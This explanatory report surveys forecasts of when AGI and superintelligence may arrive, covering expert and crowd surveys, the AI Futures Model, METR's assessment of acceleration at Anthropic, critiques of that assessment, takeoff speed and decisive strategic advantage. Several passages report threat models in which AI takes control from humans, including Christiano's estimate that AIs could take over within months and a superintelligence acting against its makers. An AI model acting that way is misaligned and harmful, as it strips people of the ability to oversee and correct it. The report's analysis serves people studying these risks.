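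The 2050 figure leaves out the one-in-five chance that most panellists will not agree this century that AGI exists. A person who held exactly the median views would see only a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and would reach even odds in the second half of the 2050s. AGI could arrive before the panel agrees that it exists, because experts may go on arguing for some time after a system meets the definition.

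It is also curious that this date is no earlier than the one Grace and colleagues got. The panel's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Who answers and how they are asked must explain part of the difference. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that, across the field, people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, even after they agree on a definition.

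Crowd forecasts are much earlier. Metaculus, a forecasting website that anyone can join, has separate questions for two grades of AI. The lower grade is "weakly general" AI. The Decoder described it in 2023 as a single system that can do a set of tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture. About 1,800 forecasters put its arrival at September 2027. About 1,900 forecasters put the arrival of "general" AI at November 2030, with a 25 per cent chance by March 2028 and a 75 per cent chance by October 2036. These figures date from July or earlier, so they may not reflect the news of autumn 2026.

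The rules for the higher grade, reproduced on another forecasting site as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, require one program that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. The judges may send it text, images and audio, and are told to ask difficult questions. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the Metaculus criteria also include robotics. None of these criteria requires the AI to outperform professionals across the economy, so the Metaculus crowd and the expert panel may disagree by less than the twenty years between their dates.

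The crowd's date has also stopped getting earlier. In February 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, seven months earlier than the 2026 forecast. The middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038 at that time, and has since narrowed at both ends.

On another Metaculus question, 357 forecasters estimated how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. Their median was 28 months, with the middle half of forecasts between about eight months and almost ten years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the same site's date for ordinary general AI. Medians from separate questions can't simply be added, and different people answered each question, but the mismatch is a reason not to read the crowd's forecasts as a single consistent timeline.

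On two smaller Metaculus questions relevant to military planning, the crowd gave an 87 per cent chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit company and an 11 per cent chance that it would be part of a government project. It also put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1 per cent. Most of these forecasters expect AGI soon and don't expect it to kill everyone, although a singleton could take control and leave people alive.

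People who enter AI forecasting contests seem to expect the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for "HLMI", which here meant AI better than people at every *cognitive* task. They had volunteered to predict AI benchmarks, so they were not a random sample of any group, though their forecasts could still be right. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and experts had both expected too little progress over the previous eighteen months, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

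AI researchers have become more worried about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that opinion about policy whether they expected AGI in 2030 or in 2060.

### What people inside the laboratories expect

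In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". In an accompanying comment, the AI researcher Shengjia Zhao wrote that the laboratories were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence.

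Neither the statement nor Zhao's comment gives a date, and the signatories are self-selected. Their companies also gain if investors and recruits believe that AI is advancing fast. But people who only wanted to raise their employers' share prices would probably not ask for a way to slow it down.

Forecasters revised their timelines again in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Forecasters who work from measured trends, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than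 on the best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz thinks the odds of reaching SAR in 2027 are somewhat below even.

Mowshowitz also complains that people use "timelines" for at least six different events, including the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Nearly every survey and crowd forecast concerns when a system will have particular abilities. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is one of the few to have estimated when a takeover could happen. In Mowshowitz's account, Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until safety and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz is less alarmed, and considers it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027.

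## What do models built on measured trends say?

Trend models, unlike surveys, calculate a date by extending a measure that has grown steadily for years until it reaches a chosen level. In November 2026, the builders of the best-known trend model expected that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027. Eleven months earlier, they had not expected even an easier milestone until late 2029 or early 2032, depending on the forecaster. The latest change came mainly from new evidence about a single company, and people disagree about how much that evidence proves.

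### From a trend to a date

Anyone building a trend model has to decide four things:

1. Which measure of capability to follow, such as test scores or the computing power ("compute") that goes into training a system.
2. How fast the measure is growing, and whether that growth will last.
3. What level of it counts as the milestone.
4. How much AI will speed up its own development along the way.

If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the first three decisions are enough to calculate a date: the number of doublings between today's level and the milestone, multiplied by the doubling time, gives the time remaining. The milestone level is usually the weakest input, since nobody has yet seen a system that reaches it. An error in that level shifts the date more when growth is slower. Setting the level eight times too low leaves out three doublings, which makes the date one year too early if the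 measure doubles every four months and six years too early if it doubles every two years.

Ajeya Cotra built the most influential early model in 2020, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra measured progress by training compute, with milestones based on biology. The lowest was roughly the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up, and the highest was an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra projected trends in chip prices, algorithms and budgets to find when somebody could afford a training run of each size. After weighting the possibilities, Cotra estimated a 50% chance that AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's would arrive by about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved the date to about 2040.

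Later forecasting models mostly use "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as the factor by which an older AI model's compute would have had to increase to match a newer one, using only the older algorithms. If the newer AI model used twice the compute, and better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

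### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its AI Futures Model, which covers several milestones. An AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can also replace the company's research staff. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, making it the closest of the three to what most surveys mean by human-level AI.

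The calculation starts with effective compute, which grows as companies buy chips, hire researchers and improve their software. The team then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, which it first did using METR's "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, at 80 per cent reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thought time horizons were now doubling every four months. At that pace, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

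A serious weakness of time horizons, which the team admitted, is that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In August 2026 the team therefore added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

In the uplift method, forecasters extend the trend in uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

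But people disagree about the present uplift. An earlier METR study found at most 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. If Kokotajlo's other two inputs stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, twenty months earlier.

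Revenue is easier to measure, but it can mislead in another way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times, and growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

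From the Automated Coder stage onwards, the AI Futures Model also tracks "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running. An SAR needs this as well as coding skill. As AI improves at both, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and produces better AI. The supply of chips limits this loop, because experiments need chips to run. Since August, the model has also included the time needed to train a new system before a software improvement can have any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

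The team runs the model many times, drawing each input from a range that a forecaster considers plausible, and gets a spread of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. In August Brendan Halstead's version put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 at nearly 90 per cent. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 80 per cent. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that its members might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

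All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. A treaty, a law or an agreement among companies to slow down would make the dates later.

### What acceleration does to a date

An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth decision, about how much AI speeds up its own development, matters so much. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old rate of progress.

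- If the rate has doubled and stays there, the milestone is two years away.
- If the rate starts at double and grows smoothly, so that it doubles again each year, the milestone is about 1.25 years away.

In the accelerating case, *t* years bring as much progress as 2 × (2^*t* − 1) ÷ ln 2 years at the old rate. The equivalent reaches 4 years when *t* is about 1.25.

If progress accelerates, misjudging the distance to the milestone makes little difference to the forecast date. If the milestone were eight years away at the old rate instead of four, the accelerating case would reach it in about 1.9 years, only eight months later. A sceptic who thinks there is twice as much work left as an optimist does can therefore still forecast nearly the same date, provided they both expect the acceleration to continue.

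Misjudging the speed makes more difference. The original four years of work would take just over three years at a steady 1.3 times the old rate, but sixteen months at a steady three times. METR considered both rates plausible when it tried to measure the actual rate at Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

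METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

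The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

The evidence that AI progress is accelerating also depends heavily on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with a one-off jump for Claude Mythos Preview. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to believe, but outsiders can't test those models to check the most important data points.

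METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80 per cent, and stressed how uncertain this was. Other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

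Readers have to take part of this on trust. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers speed up. Mowshowitz inferred that the redacted evidence made the case stronger. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

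Like the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic had mixed incentives. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but during METR's visit its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the whole industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold, for progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future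 models.

Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Later, then much earlier

The assessment reversed a trend in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's members thought 2027 was the most likely year, though many readers took it as their median date. The median could be later, because the years after 2027 could together hold more than half the probability even if each was a little less likely than 2027.

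Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, and his colleagues' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, and admitted that the group kept the date partly because changing it would be annoying. Eli Lifland, another co-author, similarly explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

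| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for an intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, for an Automated Coder | Early 2032, for an Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, for an Automated Coder | Mid-2030, for an Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028, for an SAR | Later than Kokotajlo's, for an SAR |
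| November 2026 | 2027, for an SAR | 2027, for an SAR |

The more recent forecasts in the table give earlier dates for harder milestones. In December 2025, Lifland thought AI was as likely as not to automate coding by early 2032. Less than a year later, he expected it to automate all of AI research in 2027.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. But in November the group found that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right, because the earlier grades averaged many measures and the November one used only AI's contribution to research speed.

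Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get roughly that number is to treat the 80 per cent as a share of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up at least this large in November at less than 4 per cent.

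They then worked out a date for SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
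| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

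The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company over about a year, and several depend on self-reports from its employees or models. The February date also comes from a model that had just been badly wrong. Keeping only the runs that matched November's surprise corrects the starting point but still assumes the rest of the model is sound. When the team also required the runs to match its estimate of a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moved later.

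The forecasters settled on SAR in 2027 and a 35 to 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a rougher method and got an even earlier date. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, far sooner than 2050, though Cotra did not present this as a forecast. Cotra worked at METR when the piece came out, but had no part in the assessment.

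### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The most detailed criticism comes from Karthik Tadepalli, who first wrote an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings and then changed his mind. Two of his objections in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) concern the 80 per cent that METR credited to AI.

METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli noticed that it had not ruled out growth in compute for *experiments*, the smaller runs in which researchers test ideas. He thought Anthropic had almost certainly increased its experiment compute faster than usual. If AI helps researchers think of more ideas and code them, the company will want more chips to test them.

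In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he put numbers on this with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, and the company multiplies its experimental compute by *K* to keep up, progress also becomes *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 per cent of this gain and compute 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20 per cent to other causes.

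The weak point, as Tadepalli acknowledged, is the assumption that each extra chip costs the same however many Anthropic uses. If the cost rises because the company has to outbid others or divert chips from paying customers, it would add less compute, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. He calculated that the cost would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling of compute to bring that share back to 80 per cent.

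Spending data don't show whether experimental compute has grown faster than the trend. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth is in line with the trend of fourfold a year, and the total includes the cost of serving customers. Experimental compute could have grown faster than the trend only if Anthropic gave it a larger share of the total.

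Tadepalli also doubted that AI was helping researchers as much as they reported. METR described informal Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. The answers reached a 12-fold speedup in October, though METR treated them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had used a lower speedup, 7-fold, in his explainer and found that it would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is close to what Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report.

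Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict test for claims about how much AI raises productivity. An uplift of 4, for example, means that a company would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. By this test and Greenblatt's equation, an uplift of 7 is worth about as much as eleven times the experimental compute. If Anthropic had that uplift, it should prefer losing 91 per cent of its experimental compute, or 98 per cent of its researchers, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli suspected that its researchers would reject both trades.

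OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli calculated that those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat larger. The comparison is also slightly unfair because it involves a different company and leaves out any contribution from GPT-5.2 itself.

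METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that did not rely on self-reports. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so switching to the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This is better evidence than self-reports, but it covers one well-defined task of the kind AI is best at, so the gain across a researcher's whole job is probably smaller.

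If Tadepalli is right about compute, the February 2027 forecast is weakened more than the July and September ones, because it depends heavily on AI accelerating its own development. The later two assume only that the recent pace continues, whatever the cause. METR did not foresee a serious shortage of experimental compute in the next twelve months, and Tadepalli agreed, because Anthropic could keep adding more. Until late 2027, then, extra chips could sustain the pace about as well as better AI could. After that, the cause matters more, since chips cost money and take time to make.

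### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's other main objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured progress in AI research. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that is superhuman at this research masters other expert work fairly soon afterward, so evidence for an early SAR is also evidence for an early TED-AI. People who expect a long wait usually dispute that link because they think AI will need data from other fields that it can't produce by writing better software. An AI researcher can test an idea, see the score and try again, but military planners can't fight many wars to find out which campaign plan works.

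METR's assessment gives no new evidence for or against this view. Tadepalli found the bottleneck plausible but said he had not thought about it enough to take a firm position. The objection therefore weakens the forecast for TED-AI much more than the forecast for SAR. How long the step between them might take is a separate question.

Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind. Like many others, he had stopped counting it among the leading laboratories, partly because he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to extend their lead with their better internal models. Then DeepMind's Gemini 4 models did extremely well on public tests in the autumn. If AI assistance already decided who led the field, a company with weaker assistants should have struggled to catch up. Tadepalli conceded that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, but its recovery is at least some evidence against the idea that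 one company's AI is about to put it far ahead of every rival.

He thought people had reacted too strongly to METR's findings, while Mowshowitz complained that they had reacted too late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months. Even close observers had underestimated it. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Mowshowitz worried that some people now expected superintelligence in 2027, when it was only a possibility. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

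## How long could it take to get from human-level AI to a singleton?

To take control from humans, an AI that took over AI research in 2027 would still have to become far more capable than people in almost every field, get far enough ahead to dominate every rival, and then act against its makers. Estimates of how long it would take to reach superintelligence range from minutes to decades. Hardly any published forecasts give dates for the other two steps, and either might never happen.

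### How fast could takeoff be?

"Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People could try out policies, train specialists and negotiate treaties, and better ideas would overtake most of what they had prepared in advance.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use the institutions and security systems they already had, but wouldn't have time to build new ones.
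- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It might be over before anyone noticed, so the outcome would depend on what people had set up beforehand.

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect superintelligence a week later.

Bostrom's reasoning about speed starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

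Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. If the system gets good enough at designing AI, it reaches a "crossover", after which it does more to improve itself than everyone else does. From then on, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

Bostrom gives the example of a system that doubles in ability every 18 months while people do the work of improving it. If the system keeps getting easier to improve in the same way after it takes over most of that work, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the takeover the system is a thousand times as capable. Mathematically, its capability becomes infinite at month 18, so the assumptions must fail before then. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the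 system, stays constant instead, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. Bostrom meant these as illustrations, since nobody had measured recalcitrance anywhere near human level.

He expected it to be low because a new human-level machine might have large reserves of knowledge and hardware to draw on. A machine that had read very little could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks, and its owners could rent more computers to run more copies. The reserve of knowledge has mostly gone, because developers now train their models on much of the internet from the start. The hardware reserve looks larger than ever. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) considered what would happen once AI did research at expert level for about what today's systems cost to run. The chips that a single leading developer already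 has could then do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ.

Few recent writers defend a takeoff of hours or days, and most of the current debate is over whether it would take months or years. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the faster scenario "simply absurd", because science and engineering projects don't move that quickly and no single insight is likely to solve the problem of intelligence. Bostrom granted that nothing like it had ever happened. The Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer, but he still thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one. Current AI development is evidence against a takeoff of hours, because a training run for a leading model can take three months or more.

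### AI that improves AI software

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and several co-authors have studied whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without new chips. They focus on software because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately.

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which then improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement increases research capacity by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next round.

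Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets out the standard equation behind this work. *A* is the level of AI technology and *R* is research effort:

rate of change of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people or machines working in parallel sometimes duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient gives twice the research effort. *R* then rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write the condition as a ratio:

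*r* = λ ÷ β > 1

*r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If nobody duplicates work (λ = 1) and *r* is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 19 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows. Each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 28 per cent less if it is 1.9. The AI Futures Model uses the same test with different symbols, as Eli Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast.

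Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite estimates based on past progress that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

That is far from certain. With *r* at 1.5 and no duplicated work, progress becomes ten times as fast only when software is a thousand times as efficient as it was when AI took over the research. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode with Davidson, his colleague James Tillman doubted one estimate of the limit, which is based on an imagined ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

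Tadepalli has a different complaint about the simple formula. It treats researchers as interchangeable, so that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can handle, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can handle at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs both of these to be true:

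*r*(efficiency) = λη ÷ β > 1

*r*(capability) = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Here η is how strongly efficiency rises with the level of technology, μ is how strongly the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and σ is how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another.

From recent data, Tadepalli estimated the efficiency figure at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the capability figure at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth produced one.

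The 49 per cent mostly reflects ignorance about one number, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, which would make an explosion less likely. It also holds the total number of chips fixed, while companies keep buying more.

### Experiments, training time and data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Their main model implied that it can, very easily. Their alternative model, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, implied that extra thinking is almost worthless without extra chips. The two models have opposite implications for whether a software explosion is possible, and the data on research computing and wages were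 too sparse to determine which is right.

Past AI research gives mixed evidence on whether small experiments can show which ideas will work at large scale. Tillman pointed out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, shows its benefits only at large scale. An automated researcher with a small budget might test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. But Chan and colleagues note that people already make useful predictions about large models from very small ones, and better research methods might improve those predictions.

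Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. If every new generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers were. That would rule out a takeoff over a weekend, but AI could still advance far faster than defence ministries buy equipment. Developers can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run.

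Data may matter more for a *general* superintelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data separately from the chips used for research, because a company can discover a better algorithm and still lack the data to train a more capable model with it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, which is harder in fields with slow feedback, such as biology. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence across every field, while Davidson thinks data shortages won't stop an intelligence explosion.

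If Reed is right, AI could be far better than people at software and mathematics for years before it met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually every field. This would give governments more time, though a very large advantage in hacking alone could already be dangerous.

### From months to decades

Forecasters have mostly predicted that this step would be short. The AI 2027 scenario puts about a year between the automation of coding and superintelligence. To get figures like this, the team guessed how long people alone would need for each stage, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, three years of human work at five times the speed takes a little over seven months. Lifland told AXRP that the guesses about how long people would need were probably the method's biggest weakness.

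His own median for the same step, in an interview published in August 2026, was two years, but he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of taking more than ten. He counts an AI as superintelligent only if its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human. A simple model of Davidson's, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, gives superintelligence in about a year if a software explosion happens. Tadepalli puts the odds of such an explosion near even, so the one-year figure covers only about half of the possibilities.

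Some of the shortest estimates are for a weaker form of superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses the word for AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. AI that greatly exceeds them would come later, even if only slightly.

Subtracting one median date from another will probably give the wrong length for takeoff. Lifland's median dates for an Automated Coder and for AI better than top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 15 months. Both can be true because the forecasts have long tails. A small chance of a very long delay at each stage pushes the later median date back without changing the gap he considers typical.

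The shorter estimates also depend on models of how AI research works now. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, who weren't using such a model, gave a one-in-four chance that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take more than thirty years. It could still take that long if experiments are hard, data is missing or there are limits on how much software can improve.

### When a lead becomes decisive

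A superintelligence wouldn't automatically have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the leading project's head start over the next one. If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader completes it before the runner-up begins. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

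For typical distances he looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | Approximate lag between the first and second country |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | 60 months |

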